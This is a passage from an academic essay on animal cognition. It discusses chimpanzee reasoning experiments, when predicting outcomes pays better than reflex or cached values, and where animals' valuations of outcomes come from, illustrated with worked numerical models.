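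Jones and Call found that all nine chimpanzees took the half grape more often when they hadn't seen the baiting. Averaged across individuals, they took it about 53% of the time after hidden baiting and 11% after visible baiting. A chimpanzee that guessed where the grape was and believed its guess should have kept its cup whether or not it had seen the baiting.

The chimpanzees may have had a weaker memory of a grape they hadn't seen go under a cup, or may have learned to associate the screen with failure. The next experiment therefore used the screen every time and varied the number of cups between one and two. Ten chimpanzees took the half grape about 37% of the time with two cups and 11% with one, though three showed no difference. This is good evidence that they didn't treat every guess as fact. Still, a chimpanzee could have learned that it often missed the grape when there were two cups,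 without representing the grape as possibly under either.

In later experiments, the experimenter removed the cup that the chimpanzee hadn't chosen and showed what was under it. The chimpanzee's own cup had to be empty if the removed cup held the grape, and had to hold the grape if the removed cup was empty. In the final version, nine chimpanzees took the half grape about 71% of the time when the removed cup had held the grape and 13% when it had not. Jones and Call conclude that chimpanzees can solve both forms of the disjunctive syllogism. The results show that the chimpanzees linked the contents of the two cups, but an animal that only guessed could pass this test by dropping its guess when it saw the grape elsewhere. The earlier experiments are better evidence that the chimpanzees could doubt a guess, because they gained no new information about the grape.

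### Doubting a guess and seeing the alternative

An animal could doubt a guess without representing two possibilities. It might represent the grape as under the left cup, with low confidence, without also representing it as possibly under the right cup. Low confidence would be enough to make half a grape attractive. It wouldn't lead the animal to put a second hand under a second exit, which apes have mostly failed to do.

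Some chimpanzees probably register that their guesses may be wrong, which counts against the strict version of Leahy and Carey's proposal. But the evidence that any nonhuman animal represents two outcomes as excluding each other is much weaker. The best performances come from a few individuals, and where an animal succeeds only after many trials, as Nammei did, reward could have shaped its behaviour without any insight.

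A better test would combine the strengths of the existing tasks. The chimpanzees would practise the two-handed action first, as in Engelmann's study, but there would be only one reward, as in the forked tube. Both exits would be visible in every condition, with one of them plainly blocked in the control. Researchers would count only each animal's first test trial, to exclude learning during the test. If the true rates were 72% in the test and 49% in the control, they would need about 67 chimpanzees in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, whereas the platform study had 16.

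## When does predicting outcomes pay better than reacting?

The devaluation experiments showed that rats can act on what they expect an action to bring, but not why natural selection would have favoured this ability. Predicting outcomes takes time and brain tissue, and many animals get by on fixed responses and learned scores. The ability must have given animals a benefit that a simpler mechanism did not, or the same benefit with fewer resources.

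### When is a cue worth using?

A common starting point is Godfrey-Smith's environmental complexity thesis, that "the function of cognition is to enable the agent to deal with environmental complexity". Complexity here means variety. A pond that sometimes freezes is more complex, at least in temperature, than one that never warms or cools. Seth explains in *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis* that the thesis makes complexity necessary but not sufficient for cognition. The conditions that vary must matter to the animal and have a stable link with something it can observe. An insect can use day length to prepare for frost only if short days reliably come before frost.

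Even a stable link is usually imperfect. Godfrey-Smith (1996), in *Adaptive plasticity*, asked when an animal should act on an imperfect cue and when it should ignore the cue and always do the same thing. Take the reed warbler, an example that Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, uses. Cuckoos sometimes lay eggs in its nest, and these can look very like its own. The warbler can keep every egg (action 1) or throw out the one that looks odd (action 2). Compared with always keeping every egg, responding to the odd look pays when:

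(1 − P) × I₂ × Pr(C₂|S₂) > P × I₁ × Pr(C₂|S₁) + c

S₁ is the state in which all the eggs are the warbler's own, and S₂ is the state in which one is a cuckoo's. P is the probability of S₁, and 1 − P is the probability of S₂. C₂ means that the warbler takes action 2, throwing out an egg. Pr(C₂|S₂) is its hit rate, how often it throws out an egg when one is a cuckoo's, and Pr(C₂|S₁) is how often it throws one out by mistake. The stakes, I₁ and I₂, are the amounts the warbler loses by taking the wrong action in S₁ and in S₂, and c is the amount it loses by having and running the mechanism.

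A warbler that responds to the cue acts like one that keeps every egg, except when it throws an egg out. The left side of the formula is what it gains on average by doing so correctly, and the right side is what it loses by doing so wrongly, plus what it loses by having the mechanism.

Suppose P is 0.8, both stakes are 10, the hit rate is 0.9 and the error rate is 0.1. The gain is 0.2 × 10 × 0.9 = 1.8 and the loss from mistakes is 0.8 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.8, so responding to the cue is worthwhile if c is below 1.0. If cuckoos are rarer and P is 0.95, the gain falls to 0.45 and the loss rises to 0.95, so the warbler should ignore how the eggs look even if c is zero.

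Equal stakes are unrealistic here, because a warbler loses one egg by wrongly rejecting it but can lose its whole brood to a cuckoo chick. If I₁ is only 2, the expected loss from mistakes is 0.95 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.19, and the cue is worth using again as long as c is below 0.26. A detector can therefore be worth having even for a rare danger, if failing to respond does enough harm.

Godfrey-Smith's first version of the model counted only the penalties for wrong decisions. The next chapter of his book, *The signal detection model* (1996), added a penalty for having the mechanism and let the organism affect how reliable its cue is. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, extended this by modelling a jellyfish that can swim briskly either all the time, in case a predator is near, or only when it senses one. The jellyfish can evolve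 a better or worse sensor, and it can also evolve how strong a signal must be to make it flee. Good sensors use a lot of energy, and a blowfly's retina alone uses 8% of the fly's energy.

This makes it puzzling that animals ever began to use information, since the earliest sensors were presumably poor. Suppose that swimming through every safe moment would reduce a jellyfish's fitness half as much as drifting through every dangerous one. In Turner and colleagues' equation, a jellyfish with a weak sensor and a threshold that treats both errors alike rests in 60% of safe moments but also in 40% of dangerous ones. Compared with always swimming, it gains 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30 and loses 0.40, so it would do better to swim all the time. With a much lower threshold for swimming, it rests in only 11% of safe moments but in just 4% of dangerous ones. It gains about 0.05 and loses 0.04, a small net benefit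 if the sensor itself reduces fitness by less than the difference. An animal can therefore begin to benefit from a poor sensor if it swims needlessly far more often than it drifts in danger.

Some organisms cope with varied conditions without detecting them. Some plants, for example, produce seeds that sprout in different years, so that one drought doesn't kill them all. The biologist Draghi expects this strategy, called bet-hedging, to work better than flexible responses when those responses are demanding or slow, or when cues are unreliable, and expects a mixture of the two when conditions are partly predictable.

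### A reflex can satisfy the condition

None of this requires an animal to represent an option or an outcome. The warbler could satisfy the inequality with a reflex that makes it throw out any egg of the wrong colour. Spurrett mentions that a warbler might also reject eggs more readily if it has recently seen a cuckoo. That is sensible because a cuckoo nearby lowers P, but a reflex with two triggers could produce the same behaviour.

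Turner and colleagues define cognition broadly enough to include a sea sponge that releases waste when it detects a strong current. Lyon, in *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition*, applies Godfrey-Smith's thesis to bacteria. Microbiologists already use the number of signalling proteins encoded in a bacterium's genome to gauge how complex its surroundings are, though Lyon warns that this number isn't always a good guide to how complex the bacterium's behaviour is. If the thesis applies to sponges and bacteria, it can't by itself explain what is special about a rat that knows which lever delivers which food.

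Seth also objects that Godfrey-Smith uses "cognition" for both flexible behaviour and the machinery behind it, when one can be complex without the other. An ant that turns away from any lump of sand beside it will trace an intricate path across a beach. The biologist Konrad Lorenz found that a mother duck's various ways of caring for her ducklings each had a different trigger, so nothing inside the duck need correspond to "parenting", even though her care looks to us like a single activity.

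So we have a good explanation of why animals respond differently in different circumstances, but we still need to explain why some of them represent what their responses will bring about.

### Knowledge with more than one use

*Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), by the philosopher Kim Sterelny, proposes a partial answer. It starts with what Sterelny calls detection agents, which respond to a particular cue with a particular response. These do well where important things produce clear cues. But prey hide, predators stalk and cuckoos lay deceptive eggs, so the same danger can produce many different cues, none of them reliable. Sterelny calls such environments translucent. An animal that combines several cues can track a predator even as its appearance, smell and sound change.

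Sterelny uses the term "decoupled representation" for an internal state that tracks something in the world without being tied to any one response. A warbler that represents the presence of a cuckoo this way could inspect its eggs, stay closer to the nest, chase the cuckoo off or build somewhere else next time. Combining cues isn't enough to make a representation decoupled, because a warbler could combine ten of them and use the result only to throw out eggs. The more uses an animal has for a piece of information, the more it gains from storing that information separately from any of them.

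This explains why an animal might represent how things are. It also helps explain outcome prediction, because a model of what actions lead to is knowledge the animal can use in many ways. But a decoupled representation of a cuckoo doesn't require the warbler to predict what will happen if it leaves the nest, because the warbler could have a separate rule linking the cuckoo to each response.

Spurrett applies the environmental complexity thesis to evaluation. Actions differ in how much energy, water and time they use, how risky they are, and what they gain the animal, and its needs keep changing. He argues that representing the values of the available actions is a plausible way to use the body's capacities efficiently. A cached value would often be enough for this, so his argument supports the evolution of evaluations but not necessarily of outcome predictions. Whether drives could do much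 of this evaluation, as Sterelny thought, is a question about where values come from.

### Putting separate facts together

The philosopher David Papineau deals more directly with outcomes in *The Evolution of Means-End Reasoning* (2001). He considers a series of simple creatures that respond to conditions, take their needs into account and learn from reward. Each can embody quite sophisticated information about which actions work, but only as a disposition to do a certain thing in a certain situation, so the creature can't combine that information with anything else it has learned. For Papineau, means-end reasoning involves representing general facts about what leads to what and using them together to work out a new way of getting something.

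Suppose a rat discovers while exploring that turning a wheel opens a gate, but there is no food around at the time. Later an experimenter carries the rat to the other side of the gate, where it finds fruit. The next time it is hungry and on the wrong side, it will turn the wheel if it can combine the two facts. If it has only cached values, its score for the wheel is still zero, because turning it has never led to a reward. The score can't rise until the rat turns the wheel by chance and finds the fruit.

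Predicting outcomes helps a rat more when it knows what more of its actions lead to. If it has learned ten ways of reaching various gates and then discovers fruit behind all the gates, it can predict that all ten ways lead to fruit. An animal that learns only from reward has to try each way before it learns to use it. This difference could matter a great deal where a trial is dangerous or the fruit will be gone by tomorrow.

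Papineau describes a real advantage of means-end reasoning over trial and error, but this doesn't by itself show that the ability evolved because of that advantage. He took seriously the possibility that means-end reasoning was a by-product of abilities that had evolved for something else. An animal can predict the outcome of a familiar action, as a rat does in a devaluation test, without being very good at combining facts it learned on separate occasions.

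### Schulz and the cost of a long table

Schulz argues in *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making* that representation can help an animal do more efficiently what it could also do by reflex. He therefore thinks the search for things only a representing animal can do is partly misdirected. He admits that representation is usually slower than reflex and takes more attention, but he thinks it can still be worthwhile because an animal that relies only on reflexes may need an enormous table of responses, much of it redundant.

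His example is an ape that has to decide whether to join a coalition. Suppose it can perceive an attractive coalition in six ways and an offer to join in five, from a hand gesture to a movement of the eyes. A purely reflexive ape needs 30 links to joining, one for each combination of the two kinds of perception. An ape that first forms the representations "attractive coalition" and "offer" needs eleven links to produce them and one rule that says to join when both are present. If joining such coalitions becomes dangerous, the reflexive ape has to change all 30 links, while the other ape has to change only its one rule.

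That part of the argument concerns representations of how things are. The ape could still go straight from "attractive offer" to "join" without representing what joining will bring. Schulz treats representations of goals separately. These let an animal compute its response instead of storing much of the table, but his rules for what to do need not include a measure of how good the result is. To apply his argument to the rat, we have to assume that the rat predicts outcomes and assigns values to them.

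Suppose the rat meets 20 situations and can take any of four actions in each. A rat with cached values stores 20 × 4 = 80 scores. Banana pellets are the best food available in twelve of these situations, and then they spoil. With the numbers from the fork (3 for a healthy banana meal, −5 for a spoiled one and 2 for the alternative), the rat with cached values needs two bad meals in each of the twelve situations before it changes its choice, or 24 in total. A rat that chooses by expected outcomes lowers the value of banana pellets once, after its first bad meal, and then chooses correctly in all twelve.

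The rat with the world model avoids 23 bad meals, each of which would have left it 7 points worse off than the alternative, so it saves 161 points. If predicting outcomes uses an extra 0.1 points per decision, it is worthwhile when a food turns bad more often than about once in 1,610 decisions. This example illustrates Schulz's claim that frequent change favours representation.

His claim about the size of the table does not hold. A rat with a world model has to store where each of its 80 actions leads, plus a value for each kind of food. With five foods, that makes 85 entries, compared with 80 for a rat that caches one score per action. The model saves space only when the rat has several needs. If the rat wants food, water and salt at different times, caching takes 240 scores, while the model takes the same 80 predictions plus five values for each need, or 95 entries. The rat could save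 more if its predictions followed from general rules. A rat that knows its position on a map and the effect of taking a step needn't store the result of every step from every place.

### Could reflexes do the same things?

In the discussion of Schulz's post, the philosopher Shannon Spaulding asked whether some decisions are possible only for an animal that can represent its options. Schulz agreed that some are hard to make by reflex. If an animal represents that A causes both B and C, it can see at once that it should change A, not C, to bring about B. But he thought a sophisticated enough reflexive creature could imitate this by quickly learning that changing A works better.

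A long enough table of responses could produce any finite set of behaviour, as in noughts and crosses, so Schulz must be right in one sense. But something has to fill in the table. Natural selection can supply an entry for a situation that the animal's ancestors met often, and learning can supply one for an action the animal has tried. Neither can supply the right entry for a new combination before anyone has tried it. Yet once Adams and Dickinson's rats had come to dislike a food, they pressed less for it without first having to earn it again.

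Predicting outcomes therefore seems to give an animal a new ability, which is to get some things right the first time. Schulz allows that prediction may have benefits of this kind as well as improving efficiency. The disagreement is about which mattered more. It narrows if new situations are rare and early mistakes do little harm, because being right the first time is then only slightly better than being right the second time.

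A simpler mechanism may also work as well as predicting outcomes. If a rat recoils from the smell of banana after falling ill, that one association corrects its behaviour in all twelve situations, just as one changed value did. Predicting outcomes has an advantage only when the rat can't smell the banana where it has to choose, or when it must first act on something odourless, such as a wheel it has to turn.

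It is also difficult to add up the resources that reacting and predicting each require. Unlike a person using a printed table, a reflexive animal doesn't search through its reflexes before acting, so having more of them needn't slow it down. An unused reflex takes only the resources needed to grow and maintain the connection. Schulz's comparison needs a common measure, such as energy spent per correct decision, and the length of a table doesn't provide one.

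### Where does perception end?

Schulz's account depends on a difference between reacting to what one perceives and reacting to a representation the mind forms afterwards. One commenter on his post pointed out that even fast reactions usually involve several stages of neural processing, which may detect edges or blobs before the animal moves. The commenter suggested that representation becomes useful when a fact stays true for more than a few hundred milliseconds, so the animal can keep a record of it and organise its quick reactions around that record.

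Schulz replied that his argument needs only some distinction between perception and cognition, and could work even with one of degree. His reply preserves the claim that grouping cues can be efficient. But if an ape's visual system does the grouping, perception has already shortened the table, and the ape may have little to gain from a further representation. Schulz's account therefore explains less when perception does more of the grouping.

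Another commenter, Bill Skaggs, raised the case of daily rhythms, the internal chemical cycles that keep track of the time of day in plants, animals and even some bacteria. Skaggs argued that their main value is reliability, because clouds or shade can block the light but don't stop the cycle. This looks like a very old kind of representation that did not arise to shorten a table. Schulz answered that an organism has a representation if it uses light to form an internal state that represents day or night. If the rhythm works more like a clock, he considers reacting to it a reflex, because he counts detecting one's own internal states as perception.

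This reply makes the distinction hard to apply. A remembered map is also an internal state, so we need some reason for saying that a rat uses its map but merely perceives its clock. The best reason is probably that the rat can combine the map with other information to reach different conclusions, which brings Schulz close to Sterelny and Papineau. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* raises a second problem by connecting representation with rigid behaviour. If rigid responses can also depend on representations, then finding a representation in an animal doesn't show that it is there to make adjustment easier.

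### What looking ahead costs

*Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition* (Del Giudice and Crespi, 2018) discusses two trade-offs that any account of planning has to include. Faster decisions tend to be less accurate, and more flexible learning tends to need more computation. Both problems get worse as an animal looks further ahead.

If a rat can take any of four actions at each step, there are 4 possible one-step sequences, 16 two-step sequences and 4⁵ = 1,024 five-step sequences. If it could check eight sequences a second, it would need 128 seconds to check all the five-step ones, and another rat may eat the food in that time. Thinking also uses energy, and a rat is easier for predators to catch while it is thinking. It can save time by ignoring most of the sequences, but it may then miss the best one.

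The predictions also become less reliable the further ahead the rat looks. If it predicts each step correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets two steps right 81% of the time, five steps right 59% of the time and ten steps right 35% of the time. A cached value avoids this because the rat doesn't have to predict the steps in between.

These drawbacks help explain why an animal that can predict outcomes would often react instead. An animal with both mechanisms needs some way to determine which one controls its next action.

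### Trusting the less uncertain estimate

The neuroscientists Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed an answer in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005). In their model, one system searches through a tree of possible actions and results, while the other uses stored values. Each estimates how good an action is and how uncertain that estimate is. The system with the less uncertain estimate controls the choice.

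Early in training, the tree search works better because it makes better use of a few experiences. Finding food once at the end of a corridor immediately changes its estimate for every known route to that corridor, whereas cached values fully reflect the discovery only after repeated trips. With more practice, the cached values become reliable. The tree search improves less because it keeps making small errors at every step.

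A simplified calculation shows how control can shift from tree search to cached values. Suppose a cached value has a variance of 4/n after n experiences, and each step of tree search adds 0.2 to the variance of its estimate. If the food is two steps away, the tree search has a variance of 0.4, and the cached value becomes less uncertain after ten experiences. If the food is one step away, this takes twenty experiences. Actions close to the food should therefore stay sensitive to devaluation for longer than earlier actions in the same sequence, which is one of the patterns Daw, Niv and Dayan set out to explain.

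The model also accounts for Adams's finding that overtrained rats keep pressing a lever for a devalued food. Falling ill away from the lever doesn't make the rat's cached value for pressing any less certain, so the rule still selects that precise but wrong estimate. Rats choosing between two actions for two foods have more cached values to learn, so according to the model their behaviour should stay goal-directed for longer.

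The model doesn't explain how a rat saves any time, because the rat must run the tree search before it can compare the two estimates. By then, the rat may as well use the result whenever it is better.

### Deliberating only when it is worth the time

Mehdi Keramati, Amir Dezfouli and Payam Piray dealt with this problem in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011). In their model, the rat first consults its cached values, which are quick, and uses their uncertainty to estimate how much it would gain by thinking further. It deliberates about an action only if:

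VPI > R × τ

VPI, the value of perfect information, is how much the rat's choice would improve on average if the rat learned exactly how good the action is. R is the average reward the rat earns per second and τ is the number of seconds it deliberates, so R × τ is the reward it gives up by deliberating.

Suppose the cached value is 3 pellets for the left arm and 2 for the right. The rat is confident about the left, but the right arm is equally likely to be worth 0 or 4. If the rat learned that the right arm was worth 4, it would switch and gain 1 pellet; if it learned that the arm was worth 0, it would go left as planned and gain nothing. VPI is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 pellets. If the rat earns 0.1 pellets a second and needs two seconds to think, it gives up 0.2 pellets by thinking, which is worth it. If food is so plentiful that the rat earns 0.3 pellets a second, it would give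 up 0.6 and should go left without thinking.

In this model, uncertainty justifies deliberation only if resolving it could change the rat's choice. If the right arm might be worth either 1 or 3, neither value would give the rat a reason to switch. The rat has most reason to deliberate when its options look similar and it doesn't know them well. This fits Tolman's observation that rats stop looking back and forth once they know a task, though they may have reasons other than deliberation for looking.

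The main weakness is the assumption that deliberation gives a perfect answer. This leaves out the errors that accumulate over many steps, which are central to Daw, Niv and Dayan's model. An animal that also accounted for these errors would deliberate less about distant outcomes than the inequality implies it should. Both models also assume that the animal already has a world model. They can show when using it is beneficial, but for it to evolve, its benefits also had to outweigh the resources needed to grow and maintain it, including while it was unused.

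### What could tell the accounts apart?

Comparing the habitats of different species won't do much to separate these explanations. Schulz says that representation should be useful where behaviour can't depend on just a few perceptions, where the response is fairly easy to compute and where conditions change often. He gives social, spatial and causal problems as examples, and acknowledges that Sterelny's account predicts it in much the same environments. Apes that plan and live in shifting coalitions are therefore evidence for both. Flexible behaviour is not enough evidence either. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* points out that simpler mechanisms can often explain it, although researchers often treat it as the best sign of sophisticated cognition.

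Experiments could at least test whether animals get the benefits each account describes. To test Schulz's account, one could train rats to reach the same food from one, four or twelve places that look different, remove the food's smell, and then make it mildly unpleasant. With the numbers used earlier, a rat relying on cached values would need 2, 8 or 24 bad meals to correct all its choices, while a rat that predicts outcomes would need only one, regardless of the number of places.

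To test Sterelny's account, experimenters would teach an animal, while it looked for food, that a sound means a predator is on one side of its enclosure. They would then see whether it also used the sound when choosing where to nest. They could test Papineau's account with the wheel and the fruit, provided that the rat never experienced them together before the test.

Passing all three tests would show that a rat could gain in all three ways, but not which gain had led selection to favour the ability. Evolving artificial agents could help because, as Seth stresses, the experimenter can examine both their behaviour and the mechanisms that produce it. Randall Beer, for example, evolved small neural networks that had to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds, and worked out how the successful ones did it.

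A similar experiment could reduce agents' fitness for every connection and every moment spent computing. It could independently vary how often foods change in value and how often agents meet new problems in which a first mistake is usually fatal. If agents evolved outcome prediction wherever values changed often, even when early mistakes were harmless, that would support Schulz. If they evolved it only where a first mistake was usually fatal, getting new things right the first time would seem more important than efficiency.

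## Where do the values placed on outcomes come from?

A rat may correctly predict that the left arm of a maze leads to food and the right arm to water, but it has no reason to choose either arm unless some outcomes matter more to it than others. Suppose it is hungry and thirsty, has young in its nest, and can smell a stoat near the food. Eating, drinking, feeding its young and hiding would all help it survive or reproduce, but it cannot do them all at once because each requires going somewhere different.

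### One body, several needs

In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett imagines an animal with a separate body part for everything it does. It would be enormous and carry many parts it hardly ever used. Real animals use the same limbs for walking, climbing and scratching, so a dog can't walk and scratch at the same time. The physiologist Charles Sherrington used the term "final common path" for the last stage at which the nervous system can settle a conflict between incompatible movements.

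An animal needs some way to settle these conflicts, though it needn't involve comparing values. Spurrett uses his efficiency argument to explain why evolution favoured what he calls preferences, which are states that represent how much the available actions or their outcomes are worth. Their scale has to be more abstract than calories, because the resource an animal needs most keeps changing. A rat dying of thirst, for example, would do badly if it ranked its options by calories.

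Preferences in this sense are evaluations, but they needn't be conscious or represent a goal, and cached values qualify. Spurrett uses the success of model-free learning programs to argue that preferences could have evolved before anything like a world model. He warns that these programs often start with much of the work done for them. A program that learns chess, for example, usually doesn't have to work out from an image which piece is a bishop.

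Some of the best evidence that brains represent the values of outcomes comes from monkeys that chose between targets by looking at them. Before the monkeys moved their eyes, activity in the circuits that control eye movements varied with the reward they could expect from each target. Spurrett also cites a later study in which these neurons reflected the value of social rewards as well as drinks. In another experiment, Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover found that rats made orderly choices between sugar solution and electrical stimulation of the brain. They concluded that the brain must represent the value of all competing rewards on a single scale. Spurrett claims only that it could, which is safer because an animal's choices can be orderly even if no single mechanism ranks all the options.

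### Drives, layers and the sea slug

Sterelny thinks most animals can manage with something simpler than values placed on outcomes. Other animals may benefit from deceiving a rat, but its stomach does not, so signals from inside the body should be reliable. A set of drives in a fixed order would then usually be enough. If fear comes before thirst and thirst before hunger, a frightened rat hides however hungry it is, and its brain doesn't have to work out how much a meal is worth.

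The roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots on a similar principle. Each layer of the control system linked what the robot sensed fairly directly to what it did, and one layer overrode another under certain conditions. Brooks argued that a robot can use the world as its own best representation. Critics of richer designs have also worried that consulting a detailed internal model would delay action. Spurrett replies that the world can't represent what a robot or an animal needs. A rat can find water by looking at a puddle, but the puddle doesn't show how much the rat would gain by drinking. Representing this gain also requires storing far less information than a detailed model of the surroundings does.

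Spurrett accepts that one behaviour can override another without any comparison of values. For example, giant sea slugs eat almost any animal matter they come across, including other sea slugs and their eggs. While laying their own eggs, they release a hormone that stops the mouth from moving, so they don't eat them. The slug doesn't need to recognise the eggs as its own or assign a low value to eating them.

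Spurrett thinks Sterelny is too optimistic about signals from inside the body. Parasites can interfere with them, and even without interference, they can be hard to interpret. Artificial sweeteners set off receptors that evolved to detect sugar. Cold receptors outnumber warm ones by about eight to one on the human nose and four to one on the cheeks, so the brain has to combine many different signals to work out whether the body is cold. These problems are a good reason to doubt that needs are easy to track, but a weaker reason to think that animals compare needs on one scale, since an animal could track each need carefully and still rank them in a fixed order.

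His better objection is that a fixed order forgoes worthwhile trade-offs. Suppose a rat can feed in one of three places, and that death would be as bad for it as losing 100 pellets:

| Place | Pellets | Chance of death | Pellets minus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.1% | 1.9 |
| B | 20 | 0.2% | 19.8 |
| C | 21 | 10% | 11.0 |

A rat that always puts safety first goes to A and gives up 18 pellets to avoid a tiny extra risk. A rat that always puts food first goes to C and accepts a large risk for one extra pellet. Only a rat that weighs food against danger goes to B.

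A defender of drives could answer that the order needn't be so crude. A rat could also choose B by rejecting any place with a risk above 1% and then taking the most food, without putting food and danger on a common scale. But if the rat is starving, so that each pellet is worth twenty times as much, C is worth 410 and B 399.8, and the rat should accept the larger risk. To choose C, it needs a threshold that rises with its hunger, which means it has begun to trade food against safety.

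Very hungry animals often take risks that better-fed ones avoid, but Spurrett points out that this doesn't show they use one set of values for everything. An animal might compare foods in detail but switch from feeding to fleeing when danger passes a threshold. He also suggests that he and Sterelny may disagree less than they seem to, because a drive that represents how strong a need is functions much like a preference. The evidence fits a mix of comparisons and thresholds better than either a strict order or a single complete ranking.

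### Why reward results instead of prescribing actions?

In *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, the economist Robson (2001) compares natural selection to a principal, such as an employer, who can either tell an agent what to do or give it a reason to seek certain results. Instructions work well in predictable situations, but values work better when an animal will face situations its ancestors never did, because it can use what it learns for itself.

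Storing a value for each food can also take less space than storing an instruction for each pair of foods. If an animal might meet any two of N foods together, it needs N(N − 1)/2 instructions but only N values. For 20 foods, that is 190 instructions or 20 values. For three foods, it needs three of either, so values save no storage, and the animal still has to compare them. This resembles Schulz's argument about efficiency, but here the saving comes from evaluation alone.

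Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, considers an animal that repeatedly chooses between options whose payoffs it doesn't know. If its values reflect the rate at which it can expect to produce offspring, a simple rule of thumb that involves no beliefs about probabilities lets it adapt as well as possible, whatever the payoffs turn out to be. Robson also shows that any rule that does this well must behave as if it used those values, but this result is only about choices and doesn't tell us whether the animal represents the values. Great tits came close to this standard in a 1978 experiment. They gave up some food early on to learn which of two options had the better chance of success, and got within 5% of the theoretical maximum.

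Evolution favours only animals that leave descendants, which raises the question of why they value food at all. One answer in Robson's survey is that a single animal has too few offspring to learn from them which foods are best. Suppose one diet gives each litter a 60% chance of surviving and another gives it 50%. A rat that tried each diet for four litters, kept the one with more surviving litters and settled ties at random would choose the worse diet about 39% of the time. Natural selection acts on the results for a great many rats, so each rat can inherit a liking for the better foods instead of having to learn from its own litters.

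Robson also compares values to the scores that the chess program Deep Blue gave to pieces and positions. The program couldn't search to the end of most games, so it had to score the positions it could reach. An animal that can look only two or three steps ahead has the same problem, because it can foresee a meal but not the grandchildren the meal might help it have.

Learning can't supply all the values an animal places on outcomes. In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) point out that if an animal learns what to do, something must evaluate the results. If the animal also learned how to evaluate them, some other evaluation must have guided that learning, so at least one has to be innate. They simulated populations of agents with small neural networks, in worlds with 16 states and four actions. In some of these worlds, the agents evolved innate evaluations accurate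 enough for learning to improve their behaviour. The evaluations also tended to misrepresent the world in systematic and often helpful ways.

### A value that corrects a mistake

In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) explain how a distorted value can help. They show that an animal would do best to value only descendants if it perfectly understood how its actions affect reproduction. An animal that predicts those effects wrongly benefits from also valuing actions such as eating.

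In their model, an animal can take or refuse an opportunity, such as a meal. Let p be its chance of surviving to breed if it eats and q its chance if it doesn't, and let p̂ and q̂ be its estimates of these chances. Breeding is worth 1, and eating has an extra value y of its own. The animal eats when:

y + p̂ − q̂ > 0

Suppose a rat always knows p, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, but believes that its chance without the meal is 1/2 when it is really 1/3. If y is zero, the rat refuses every meal with p below 1/2, even though it should accept those with p between 1/3 and 1/2. If y is 1/6, it eats whenever p is above 1/3, as it should, because its liking for food makes up for its false belief.

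Samuelson and Swinkels work through a harder case, in which q̂ is also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best value of y rises from 1/6 to 1/3, even though the rat's estimate is still 1/6 too high on average. This is because changing y slightly affects only the cases in which the rat is almost undecided. With y at 1/6, these are the cases in which q̂ is 1/6 higher than p. Since q̂ can't be higher than 1, p must lie between 0 and 5/6, and it averages 5/12. That is more than 1/3, so eating is still better on average in these cases, and a stronger liking for food would help. With y at 1/3, p averages 1/3 in the undecided cases, so a stronger liking would no longer help.

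This liking for food raises the rat's chance of breeding from 50% to about 52.5%. A rat that knew q exactly would have a chance of about 55.6%, so improving the estimate would be better still. Samuelson and Swinkels assume that evolution can't do this for every situation. Selection can fairly easily make animals like carrots slightly more, but it is much harder to build in knowledge of vitamin A and what it does for the body. The assumption is plausible, though their model takes it to an extreme, because the animal interprets all its information with the same rule.

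If Samuelson and Swinkels are right, the value of an action needn't match its total benefit. An animal that enjoys sex and knows what leads to it has no need to enjoy courtship as well. An option that a person doesn't take can also change how good the chosen one seems. People may be content without a steak until they can see and smell one. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that our ancestors could judge the dangers of a hunt fairly well, but not the chance of a famine next year. It would then have helped them to feel worse about leaving meat uneaten when it was in front of them, without becoming so fond of meat that they went on reckless hunts.

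Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, accept that values fill gaps in an animal's predictions, but deny that the values must therefore be unrelated to how much an action helps the animal reproduce. If animals tend to underestimate both the benefits of good actions and the harm done by bad ones, filling the gaps will make the good actions attractive and the bad ones unpleasant. This is correct, but Samuelson and Swinkels also expect very beneficial actions to have high values, so it is a weak objection to their view.

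Korb and Brumley also simulated agents that chose between two actions. The correlation between value and reproductive success was positive when the agents underestimated one of the actions and negative when they overestimated it, but its size was only about 0.012 in both cases. Each action's basic chance of success stayed the same throughout a run, a case Samuelson and Swinkels call trivial because evolution can simply reward the better action. In one set of runs the agents' predictions started out accurate and never changed, yet the value they placed on the action still averaged about 0.74, even though there was no prediction error for it to offset. Any value high enough to make an agent choose the better action every time probably did equally well.

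Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, treat happiness as a tool for ranking actions, which works best when it measures success against a changing benchmark. Suppose a rat expects ten pellets a day and finds a place that gives twelve. The new place scores +2. Once the rat expects twelve, the new place scores 0 and the old one −2, so the rat still prefers the new place but no longer gets the extra satisfaction. In people, comparisons with others can also move the benchmark, even apart from shared social norms. Such a scale is good for choosing between the options at hand but much less useful for telling whether an animal is better off than it was a year ago.

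### What a hungry rat learns by eating

Rats may inherit a liking for food when hungry, but they have to learn how much a particular food is worth to them in that state. Bernard Balleine reported in 1992 that a change in hunger altered how hard rats worked for a food only after they had eaten that food in the new state. By this result, a rat that learned to press a lever for pellets while well fed won't press harder when it becomes hungry until it has eaten the pellets while hungry. Psychologists call this process incentive learning. The rats that Heyes and Dickinson cited showed the same pattern when they went from hunger to thirst.

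Hunger doesn't automatically change the value a rat places on food pellets when it decides whether to press a lever, even though it knows that the lever produces them. Hunger changes how the rat reacts to the pellets when it eats them, and the rat has to learn their new value from that reaction.

This arrangement makes sense if evolution can't build in knowledge of every food. Natural selection can make energy-rich food taste better to a hungry animal without specifying which foods it will find or what it will have to do to get them. The rat can then learn the rest by eating. But a hungry rat may undervalue a food that it has never eaten while hungry.

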